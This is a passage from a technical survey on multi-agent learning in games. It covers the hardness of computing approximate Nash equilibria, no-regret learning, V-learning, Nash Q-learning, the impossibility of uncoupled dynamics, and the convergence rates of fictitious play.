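Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only to a degree. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-complete if $\varepsilon$ shrinks polynomially with the number of actions $n$. A constant $\varepsilon$ allows a faster search, because every two-player game has an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of order $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ actions, repeats allowed. Trying all such lists takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, slightly more than polynomial. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that this is essentially the best possible for some constant $\varepsilon$,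 assuming that PPAD-complete problems take nearly exponential time (the PPAD-ETH hypothesis).

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best polynomial-time methods guarantee an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.31 with two players and 0.5 with three. Any profile achieves $\varepsilon=1$. The paper proves that, under PPAD-ETH, for every constant $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method can guarantee it. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of the older exponential time hypothesis, which concerns logical satisfiability. The paper notes that PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of the size reported in those preprints.

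These results limit the speed of learning. If a learning rule had steps that each take polynomial time, and came within $1/n$ of equilibrium in every two-player game after polynomially many of them, running it would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. Hardness does not rule out slow convergence, or fast convergence in particular games. Learning rules can also fail to converge in three-by-three games, which a computer solves at once, so hardness does not explain those failures.

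### Why no-regret learning stops at coarse correlated equilibrium

A player learns without regret if its average payoff is at least that of the best fixed action in hindsight, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. Multiplicative weights, the rule that circled in matching pennies, achieves this against any opponents if its step size decreases at a suitable rate.

Let $\sigma$ be the empirical distribution of two players' joint play, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies. Player 1's regret for the whole history is

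$$R_1=\max_a u_1(a,\bar y)-u_1(\sigma),$$

and $R_2$ is the same for player 2. Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\text{NashConv}(\bar x,\bar y)=R_1+R_2+\big[u_1(\sigma)+u_2(\sigma)-u_1(\bar x,\bar y)-u_2(\bar x,\bar y)\big].$$

The bracket is the total payoff the players would lose if they kept their average frequencies but stopped coordinating. In a zero-sum game, the total payoff is zero with or without coordination, so the bracket is zero, which is why average play converged in matching pennies. In a general-sum game, the bracket need not shrink.

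For example, suppose two players each choose left or right and decide whether to pick up a coin worth 0.1. Each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, plus the value of any coin they pick up. Leaving the coin is strictly dominated, so both players take it in every Nash equilibrium. Now let the players alternate between both going left and both going right, always leaving the coin. Each earns 1 per round. A fixed action would match the other player only half the time and earn at most 0.6, so neither player has any regret. The empirical distribution is therefore a CCE, although it uses only dominated strategies. If the players used their average strategies independently, each would earn 0.5 and could gain 0.1 by picking up the coin. In the formula, each regret is $-0.4$ and the bracket is 1, so NashConv is 0.2.

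Multiplicative weights would not settle on this outcome, because it steadily lowers the probability of a dominated action. But the no-regret property alone does not exclude the outcome, and even learning rules that discard dominated actions can cycle, as in a three-by-three game that Shapley published in 1964.

The argument also requires exactly two players. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

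### Markov games and the price of stationary policies

V-learning extends the no-regret approach to Markov games with finitely many states and periods. For each state and period, every player keeps an estimate of its future value and runs a no-regret rule over its own actions, using the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the payoff. No player needs to see the others' actions.

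After training, at each state they reach, the players jointly draw one of their earlier visits to that state and act as they did then. The shared draw correlates their actions, so in general-sum games the method guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In two-player zero-sum games, the time-averaged policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues give the error as order $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes.

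This weaker target can be learned in far fewer episodes. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) bounds the number for one version by order $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, with $H$ periods, $S$ states and $A$ actions per player. According to *V-Learning* (2021), earlier methods based on value iteration needed a number of episodes that grows with the product of all the players' action counts. For five players with ten actions each, that product is 100,000, but V-learning's bound depends only on the ten. Later variants keep the same target. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) improves the method for games in which each player's rewards depend only on its own action and an aggregate of the others', as in the two firms' market, and leaves Nash equilibrium to future work.

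The guarantee also depends on letting policies vary with the period or the past. When there is a fixed last period, a computer can work backwards from it, solving a set of linear inequalities to find a CCE for each state and period. If policies must be stationary, there is no last period to start from, and today's play depends on future values that are themselves determined by the same play.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players and a discount factor of $1/2$. Their proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts at each state, so there is nothing to correlate and every stationary CCE is a stationary Nash equilibrium. The problem is hard even at some constant accuracy $\varepsilon$ if the equilibrium condition must hold from every starting state.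 If it must hold only on average over starting states, they prove hardness when $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/S$. They extend this result to a constant $\varepsilon$ under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that, roughly, satisfying most of the constraints in a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as satisfying all of them. A 2026 OpenAI preprint, cited by Deng and colleagues, reports a proof of the conjecture, which, if correct, would remove that assumption.

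*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that finding an approximate stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete when players don't take turns. In the games it studies, both players act and affect rewards in every state, but only one controls the transitions.

In turn-based games, an ε-Nash equilibrium is easy to find if policies can depend on the time step. The game is truncated after enough periods and solved backwards, with the one active player choosing its best action at each state. This takes polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed. The difficulty in these games therefore comes entirely from requiring stationary policies.

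### Nash Q-learning and the limits of learned values

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, estimates the value of each action at each state, assuming optimal play afterwards. In the late 1990s Hu and Wellman extended it to general-sum Markov games as Nash Q-learning. Each player estimates a value $Q_i(s,a)$ for every player $i$ and joint action $a$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, the player updates

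$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_i+\gamma\,\text{Nash}_i(s')\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\text{Nash}_i(s')$ is player $i$'s payoff in an equilibrium of the stage game at $s'$, the one-shot game whose payoffs are the current estimates.

Hu and Wellman proved convergence when players try every joint action in every state infinitely often, learning rates fall suitably, and the stage games meet one of two conditions throughout learning. Either every stage game has a global optimum, a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff, or every stage game has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no player is worse off if others deviate. The updates must use the payoffs at that optimum or saddle point.

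Under either condition, a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in the equilibrium payoffs, so the errors shrink from one update to the next. In other general-sum games, a small change in the estimates can make the equilibrium payoffs jump. Few games of interest satisfy the conditions, and checking them in advance is hard because they must hold for every estimate that arises during learning.

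In 2006 Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed that the problem is not limited to the proof. The following game, which has the form they used, has two states and a discount factor of $1/2$, and only one player acts in each state. "Keep" leaves the state as it is, and "send" moves play to the other state. The entries are the rewards of players 1 and 2.

| State | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 acts) | 0, 3 | −1, 0 |
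| 2 (player 2 acts) | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

Player 1 is willing to give up a reward of 1 to send if player 2 is likely to send back, because player 1 then receives 3. Player 2 wants to send if player 1 is likely to keep, because player 2 receives 3 in every period that player 1 keeps. If player 2 always sends, player 1 should send. Player 2 should then keep, so player 1 should keep, and then player 2 should send again. No pair of deterministic stationary policies is therefore an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, each player sends with probability $1/2$.

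At that equilibrium the action values are as follows.

| State | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 acts) | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| 2 (player 2 acts) | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |

The active player is indifferent in both states, so the values are consistent with any probability of sending. If player 1's rewards are changed so that it loses 1.25 instead of 1 by sending, and loses 0.25 whenever player 2 keeps, all eight action values stay the same. But in the new game's only stationary equilibrium, player 2 sends with probability $3/4$. So no method that computes policies from action values alone can find the equilibrium in both games, even if it learns the values perfectly.

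Value iteration, which repeats the update with known rewards and transitions, never converges in the original game. Starting from zero values, the best actions in states 1 and 2 are (keep, keep), then (keep, send), (send, send) and (send, keep), and then the cycle repeats. The stage game at state 1 has a global optimum but no saddle point in the first round, and a saddle point but no global optimum in the third, so neither of Hu and Wellman's conditions holds in every round.

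The cycle still contains an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating if they run through the four pairs of actions in reverse order, one pair per period. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium and prove that value iteration finds one in every game of this form. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise describes value iteration as reaching a cycle of policies in general-sum games. A training run whose values keep oscillating may therefore have found a time-dependent equilibrium, but averaging its policies or stopping at one of them would lose it.

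### Learning without knowing the other players' payoffs

Most learning rules use only a player's own payoffs and the behaviour of the others. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such a rule uncoupled. In continuous time it has the form

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i),$$

where $x$ is the current strategy profile and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. Gradient ascent and multiplicative weights are examples. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even if each game has only one equilibrium. They require $F_i$ to be continuously differentiable and the equilibrium to be stable in a strong sense: all eigenvalues of the system's Jacobian matrix there must have negative real parts. The players need not try to raise their payoffs, so the result covers irrational rules too.

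One proof uses a game with three players in a circle. Each chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for choosing heads when the next player chooses tails, 1 for choosing tails when the next player chooses heads, and 0 if they match. In the only equilibrium, the player after $i$ chooses heads with probability $a_i/(1+a_i)$, which makes player $i$ indifferent between heads and tails. A player's equilibrium strategy therefore depends only on the previous player's payoffs.

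Let all three parameters equal 1, so that everyone mixes equally. If $a_3$ were 1.5 instead, player 1's equilibrium probability would be 0.6 and the others' would still be 0.5. A convergent rule must be at rest there, so player 1's rate of change, $F_1$, is zero at $(0.6,0.5,0.5)$. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so $F_1$ must also be zero at that point in the original game. The same argument works for every probability near $1/2$, so the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to player 1's own probability is zero at equilibrium. The same holds for the other two players, so every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

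Mixed strategies are not the only source of trouble. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players choose points in a disc, and near the centre each wants to play twice the other's point. The centre is the only equilibrium, and it is pure and strict. A one-dimensional version of the calculation shows why it is unstable. A convergent uncoupled rule must leave a player at rest whenever that player is already best responding, because the other player might also be content. Near the equilibrium, the rule therefore looks like

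$$\dot x_1=-\alpha(x_1-2x_2),\qquad \dot x_2=-\beta(x_2-2x_1),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive. The determinant of the Jacobian is $\alpha\beta(1-4)$, which is negative, so one eigenvalue is positive and play moves away. (The full example uses a disc because best responses this steep would create more equilibria on an interval.)

Play does converge in the two firms' one-shot game with known demand. A firm's best output falls by only half a unit when its rival produces one more, so the determinant is $\alpha\beta(1-\frac14)$. The theorem rules out a single uncoupled rule that converges in all games, but it still allows uncoupled rules that converge in particular classes. Hart and Mas-Colell list zero-sum games, potential games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies. They observe that knowing a game's class can reveal the other players' payoffs. For example, in a two-player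 zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Some convergence results also cover small general-sum classes, including the one that Wang, Acharya and colleagues treat in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games*.

More equilibria count as stable under the weaker definition in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025), which requires only that play starting near an equilibrium stay near it, as in the closed orbits of matching pennies. In the paper's two-by-two examples, an equilibrium is stable in this sense exactly when no other outcome would make every player strictly better off.

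### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Convergence seems trivial if a learning rule may use all the payoffs, because it can compute an equilibrium and move every strategy profile straight towards it. The question is more interesting if the rule must treat all equilibria alike, leaving each at rest. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that for some games no continuous deterministic rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, under a demanding definition of convergence.

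The games in their proof are degenerate, meaning that some strategy has more pure best responses than it has actions with positive probability. A three-by-three game by Kohlberg and Mertens shows the problem. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

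The game has six pure equilibria: (top, left), (top, right), (middle, right), (middle, centre), (bottom, centre) and (bottom, left). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. If that player mixes the two actions in any proportion, the result is also an equilibrium. Together these equilibria form a closed loop, and the game has no others.

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a short general argument that no continuous rule can leave every point of the loop at rest and also, after enough steps, carry the whole strategy space into a thin tube around the loop. The strategy space has no holes, so the loop can shrink to a point within it. Applying such a rule enough times to each stage of the shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the tube. This is impossible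 because the tube forms a closed ring and the loop runs once around the hole in the middle, so it cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tube.

A slight perturbation of the payoffs breaks the loop of exact equilibria, but the approximate equilibria can still surround the same hole. Milionis and colleagues therefore obtain a stronger result for ε-Nash equilibria. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the games in which no rule converges to the whole set have positive measure. Numerical results in an earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), indicate that this happens for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.09.

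Non-degenerate games have finitely many exact equilibria, so the equilibria cannot form a loop. Milionis and colleagues conjectured that convergence fails in these games too, under assumptions from complexity theory. The conjecture needs some such assumption because convergent rules do exist. The straight-line rule moves play from any starting point to one chosen equilibrium. Another construction divides the strategy space into regions, moves play towards an equilibrium in each, and blends the directions at the borders, so that every equilibrium is a rest point. Both constructions require knowing the equilibria in advance, so they cannot be used to find one.

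The open question is whether a convergent rule can have steps computable in polynomial time, even if it needs exponentially many of them. A convergent straight-line rule cannot have such steps unless P = PPAD, because a single step determines a line that passes through an equilibrium, and a computer can search that line in polynomial time. The Impossibility Conjecture, posed in 2026, extends this conclusion to every convergent rule.

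A partial result covers rules with an efficiently computable measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. Such a rule would make finding an equilibrium a local search problem and so place all of PPAD in the class of local search problems, a containment that complexity theorists doubt. The full conjecture appears to be still open. A proof that only queries the rule at chosen points cannot settle it, because an adversary could answer each query with a step of an ordinary, easily computed rule and afterwards extend those answers to a rule that converges.

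Soleymani and colleagues find the same loops in games with continuous actions and non-concave payoffs, even when the game is zero-sum. In their main example, each player chooses a point in the cube $[0,1]^3$, and player 1's payoff is

$$u_1(x,y)=x_1x_2-x_1x_3+x_2x_3-x_2+\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2.$$

The target is a first-order equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, at which no player can improve to first order by a small move. For example, the profile with both players at $(0,0,0)$ is a first-order equilibrium, but player 1 could gain 1.5 by jumping to $(1,1,1)$. The first-order equilibria of this game form a loop of six edges and one isolated point. No continuous deterministic rule can keep them all as fixed points and also draw play uniformly towards the whole set. This remains true for small approximation errors and for all quadratic zero-sum games close enough to this one.

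The theorem covers projected gradient methods and versions with momentum or other finite memory. It does not cover randomised or discontinuous rules, or rules that converge to one selected equilibrium. The last exception matters most in practice, since a user normally needs only one equilibrium.

### Random search reaches equilibrium slowly

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) recounts that researchers responded to the impossibility theorems by aiming for weaker equilibria or by adding randomness and memory to the learning rules. Randomness and memory can restore convergence without revealing anyone's payoffs.

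In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell showed that two periods of memory are enough for players to reach a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. A player repeats its last action if no player changed its action between the last two periods and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. With probability one, these random choices eventually lead the players to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, and they stay there from then on. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, one period of memory is not enough, and no uncoupled rule with finite recall makes the players' action probabilities converge to equilibrium in every game.

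The method finds the equilibrium by chance. If a game has $M$ joint actions and one pure equilibrium, the players need on the order of $M^2$ periods to hit it twice in a row. That is about 10,000 periods for two players with ten actions each, and about 10 billion for five.

Foster and Young's regret testing handles mixed equilibria. Each player plays a mixed strategy for a long block of periods, occasionally trying other actions. At the end of the block, it checks whether any action did better than its strategy by more than a set tolerance. If so, it draws a new mixed strategy at random; otherwise it usually keeps the old one. The player needs to know only its own actions and payoffs. With suitable settings, play is close to equilibrium in all but a small fraction of periods, although it keeps leaving and returning. Germano and Lugosi later showed that if the tolerance shrinks during play,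 the method converges with probability one in generic finite games.

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem does not apply to these procedures, because they are random and their memory goes beyond the current profile. But they still have to search the space of mixed strategies blindly. Two players with ten actions each have 18 free probabilities in total. If the acceptable profiles have width 0.1 in each dimension, a uniform random draw has at most about a one in 7.6 million chance of finding one.

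No uncoupled procedure converges quickly in every game. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem of Babichenko and Rubinstein about many-player games in which each player has two actions and knows only its own payoffs. To find a profile at which most players are within a certain constant of a best response, the players must exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of players, even if they can randomise. Players in an uncoupled procedure communicate only through their actions, and each action carries one bit, so any such procedure, random or not, needs exponentially many periods in some games, whether or not P equals PPAD.

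## Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player picks a best response in every round to the average of the others' past play. A player needs only its own payoffs and the others' past actions, so the rule is uncoupled. Policy-space response oracles, a later method for large games, reduce to fictitious play when they weight all past policies equally.

### The rule on a small game

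Let $\hat x_t$ and $\hat y_t$ be the frequencies with which two players have used their actions in the first $t$ rounds. Player 1 then updates by

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\hat x_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\big(a_{t+1}-\hat x_t\big),\qquad a_{t+1}\in\arg\max_a u_1(a,\hat y_t),$$

and player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Convergence here means that the frequencies approach equilibrium, even if the actions keep switching.

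In rock-paper-scissors, each player scores every action by the total payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past actions, then picks the action with the highest score. If both players start with rock and break ties in favour of the action listed first, they choose the same action as each other in every round.

| Rounds | Both play | Scores afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|
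| 1 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 2, −4, 2 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 2, 3, −5 |

Wang (2025) notes in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that each run is two rounds longer than the last. After $m$ runs, $m^2$ rounds have passed, so each new run is a smaller share of the history. After 9 rounds, the frequencies are $1/9$, $3/9$ and $5/9$, and NashConv is 0.44. After 900 rounds, the frequencies are 0.311, 0.333 and 0.356, and NashConv is 0.044.

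### Payoffs that guarantee convergence

Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game, using induction on the number of actions. In 1998 Harris gave another argument, which *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) reviews, and which makes the role of the payoffs easier to see. Measure time by $s=\ln t$ and let the steps become small, so that the frequencies $x$ and $y$ follow

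$$\frac{dx}{ds}=a-x,\qquad \frac{dy}{ds}=b-y,$$

where $a$ is a best response to $y$ and $b$ a best response to $x$. Let $W=u_1(a,y)+u_2(x,b)$ be the sum of the two best-response payoffs. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dW}{ds}=u_1(a,b)+u_2(a,b)-W.$$

In a zero-sum game, the first two terms cancel and $W$ equals NashConv, so NashConv falls like $e^{-s}=1/t$. In a general-sum game, the terms do not cancel, and $W$ follows the total payoff that the players earn. Each player's best-response payoff then approaches its average payoff, so neither player has regret in the long run. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (Ostrovski and van Strien, 2013) concludes that continuous-time fictitious play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in two-player games.

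In a potential game, the potential $\Phi$ replaces $W$. $\Phi$ is linear in each player's strategy, so moving $x$ towards $a$ raises $\Phi$ at a rate equal to player 1's regret. Summing these rates over the players gives $d\Phi/ds=\text{NashConv}$. Because $\Phi$ is bounded, NashConv must fall to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the discrete rule also converges, for any number of players.

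Berger's 2005 convergence theorem covers nondegenerate general-sum games in which one player has two actions and the other has $n$. Let $p$ be the frequency of player 1's first action, and $D$ its average payoff advantage over the second action against player 2's past play. Player 1's choice depends only on the sign of $D$, and player 2's only on $p$, so continuous-time play traces a path in the $(p, D)$ plane, however large $n$ is. Integrating the equations shows that whenever the path loops around, it crosses the line $D=0$ strictly inside its previous crossing, so play cannot keep repeating the same cycle.

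Some of these results depend on how players break ties. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, reports that Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in two-by-two games under one tie-breaking rule, and that Monderer and Sela found a two-by-two game in 1996 where it does not converge under another. Excluding degenerate games removes this dependence.

Robinson's theorem also guarantees convergence only to the set of equilibria. Suppose player 2 has three columns that give player 1 the payoffs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\frac14,\frac14)$ for its two rows. In equilibrium player 2 uses the third column, and player 1 may use its first row with any probability between $1/4$ and $3/4$. Moon proves that in games of this kind player 1's frequencies never converge to a single equilibrium if player 1 starts without prior beliefs, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

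### Shapley's game

Shapley's 1964 counterexample has two players with three actions each. Player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2's action. Player 2 earns 1 by playing action 2 against 1, 3 against 2, or 1 against 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability $1/3$ and earn $1/3$ on average.

Under fictitious play, player 1 chooses the action that player 2 has used most, and player 2 chooses the successor of the action that player 1 has used most. Suppose both start with action 1 and keep their current action when there is a tie. The first ten phases are as follows.

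| Phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (player 1, player 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 29 | 44 | 66 | 98 |

A phase ends when a new action overtakes the old leader, and the leader's head start keeps growing. When phase 10 begins, player 2 has used action 2 in 116 rounds and action 3 in only 19. It must therefore play action 3 for 98 rounds before that becomes its most frequent action and player 1 switches. From the seventh phase on, the lengths satisfy

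$$L_n=L_{n-1}+L_{n-2}-L_{n-5}.$$

The ratio of successive phase lengths approaches the real root of $\lambda^3=\lambda^2+1$, about 1.466, so the latest phase keeps making up about 32% of the history and the averages keep swinging by the same amount. In rock-paper-scissors, that share falls to zero.

The averages approach a six-sided cycle known as the Shapley polygon, along which NashConv never falls below about 0.277. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) explains that paths starting near the equilibrium spiral away from it. Fictitious play can also fail to converge in games with three players and two actions each. Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, for example, has a similar six-step cycle.

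Together, the players earn 1 per round in the cycle, compared with $2/3$ in equilibrium. Exactly one of them earns 1 in every round, because they never play the three pairs of actions that give both of them nothing. As in the coin example, their average strategies lose this coordination. Ostrovski and van Strien find that fictitious play earns more than Nash equilibrium on average in many games.

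### How slowly the averages converge

Robinson's argument bounds NashConv by order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ in an $m$-by-$n$ zero-sum game. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$, which is the rate in rock-paper-scissors. The conjecture is false, even when players never face ties between best responses.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their example, each player has $n$ actions and the payoff matrix is the identity. An adversary who chooses among tied best responses can slow the convergence rate to $t^{-1/n}$. With a fixed order for breaking ties, the same game converges at the rate Karlin conjectured.

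Wang then refuted the weaker form with a ten-by-ten game that links three copies of rock-paper-scissors and has no ties after the first round. While play stays within one copy, the top score grows as the square root of the time spent in it. Play then moves to the next copy, where this growth starts again. Phase $k$ lasts about $k^2$ rounds and adds about $k$ to the top score. After $k$ phases, about $k^3$ rounds have passed and the top score is about $k^2$, so NashConv, which is twice the top score divided by the number of rounds $t$, falls only as $t^{-1/3}$.

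Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, turn this idea into a recursion that keeps one copy of a slow game and adds actions that restore its relative scores after each long run. For every $k\ge2$ they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which NashConv falls exactly like $t^{-1/k}$, and they check the proof with the Lean proof assistant. With 76 actions the exponent is $1/8$, so halving NashConv takes 256 times as many rounds. No single power of $t$ therefore bounds the rate in all zero-sum games. It remains open which games have Karlin's rate, and whether fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$, up to a constant factor in the exponent, when each player has $n$ actions.

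Potential games can be slower still. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct a game in which both players receive the same payoff. The nonzero payoffs form a spiral that rises from a corner of the matrix to the maximum near its centre. At each step along the spiral, one player can gain by switching, but only switches once the new action's total payoff overtakes that of an action that has been accumulating payoff for a long time. Starting from the outer end, the players need at least order

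$$4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4$$

rounds to reach even an approximate equilibrium with $n$ actions each. For ten actions this expression is about 1.4 billion. The bound holds for every tie-breaking rule. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) gives similar lower bounds for regularised versions of the rule.

### Continuous actions and states

When actions are points in an interval, players can average either the actions themselves or their distribution. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) took the first route for two-player zero-sum games with compact convex action sets. They assumed that the payoff is concave in the maximising player's action and convex in the minimising player's. Harris's calculation then still works, as an inequality. Write $u$ for player 1's payoff and $V=u(a,y)-u(x,b)$ for NashConv. Then

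$$\frac{dV}{ds}\le\big[u(a,b)-u(a,y)\big]-\big[u(a,b)-u(x,b)\big]=-V.$$

The curvature assumptions give the inequality, and $u(a,b)$ cancels because both players' payoffs come from the same function. With general-sum payoffs, two different terms would remain.

Perkins and Leslie (2014) averaged distributions, so they did not need concavity. Their players use a smoothed best response, which gives an action $a$ a density proportional to $\exp(u_i(a,\sigma)/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the opponent's average distribution and $\tau>0$ sets the amount of smoothing. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) reports that the method converges in two-player zero-sum games. This result relies on the zero-sum assumption in the same way as before. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) reports that a variant also converges in a class of single-population games. The limit is an equilibrium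 of the smoothed game and therefore only an approximate equilibrium of the original.

In the two firms' one-shot game with known demand, fictitious play converges for a different reason, namely that the game has a potential. Profit is linear in the rival's output, so each firm needs to know only its rival's average output. If both firms start at an output of 1, their averages are 0.875 after two rounds and 0.854 after three, close to the equilibrium of 0.833. The dynamic game has no potential, so this argument does not extend to it.

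Andersson, Andersson and Ljung (2026), in *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs*, come closer to the full problem. They study general-sum games with any number of players, continuous actions and a continuous state that follows a stochastic differential equation over a finite horizon. In each iteration, every player solves a single-agent control problem against the others' latest policies. This literature also calls the method fictitious play, although it is repeated best response without Brown's averaging. The errors shrink by at least a constant factor per iteration. The proof allows the equation for the state to be coupled with the one for the players' costs, which an earlier proof by Han, Hu and Long, in *Convergence of Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* (2020), did not.

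The proof needs strong assumptions. All players must see the state, and random noise must move it in every direction. In addition, either the gradients of the players' value functions must be bounded, or the coefficients or the horizon must be small enough. In both cases, Andersson and colleagues also assume, without proof, that one Lipschitz constant (a limit on how sharply a function can vary with the state) covers the functions that define the policies in every iteration. Without this assumption, the errors could grow from one iteration to the next. Their experiment on lending between banks, with 2 and 20 players, does show geometric convergence.

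Weak interaction helps convergence. In the one-shot market, the firms respond only weakly to each other's output, so the error halves each time they respond to the latest output. In Shapley's game, players who responded to the latest action would cycle forever.

### Markov games

In a Markov game, an action's payoff includes future rewards, which depend on strategies that are still changing. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, have each player keep two kinds of estimate for every state: the opponent's average strategy $\hat\pi_j(s)$ and its own action values $\hat Q_i(s,a)$. At state $s$, the player picks a best response to $\hat\pi_j(s)$ in the one-shot game with payoffs $\hat Q_i(s,\cdot)$. It then updates

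$$\hat\pi_j(s)\leftarrow\hat\pi_j(s)+\alpha\big(a_j-\hat\pi_j(s)\big),$$

$$\hat Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\hat Q_i(s,a)+\beta\Big(r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v_i(s')-\hat Q_i(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\hat v_i(s')$ is the best payoff it could get at $s'$ against its current belief. Both step sizes shrink, but $\beta$ shrinks faster, so that $\beta/\alpha\to0$. Beliefs about strategies therefore change quickly while the values barely move, and play at each state resembles ordinary fictitious play in a fixed game.

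In two-player zero-sum games, the players update their values separately, so the one-shot games they play during learning are not exactly zero-sum. To prove convergence, Sayin and colleagues bound the resulting error by how far the two players' values are from summing to zero. They show that this sum tends to zero, which requires the true rewards to sum to zero. The proof then uses the fact that changing the values changes the value of a zero-sum game by at most the same amount, so discounting shrinks the remaining error. Neither step works for general-sum rewards. Even with a single state, where the method is classical fictitious play, it cycles in Shapley's game.

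Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) avoided the mismatch in a continuous-time version. Their players share one estimate of future payoffs, which changes more slowly than the strategies, so every one-shot game stays exactly zero-sum. The drawback is that the players must coordinate on that estimate.

When all players receive the same reward, different equilibria can have different values, and the discounting argument no longer works. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, rely instead on the shared value rising over time, apart from errors with a finite sum. To bound these errors, they assume that only one player's actions affect the next state. Each other player's expected future value is then the same whichever action it takes, so disagreement about future values does not change its incentives. The result also covers some games with different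 rewards, but whenever a non-controlling player changes its action, its own reward and the controller's must change by the same amount. The game between the two firms meets neither condition, because both firms' outputs affect demand and a rise in one firm's output lowers the other's profit.

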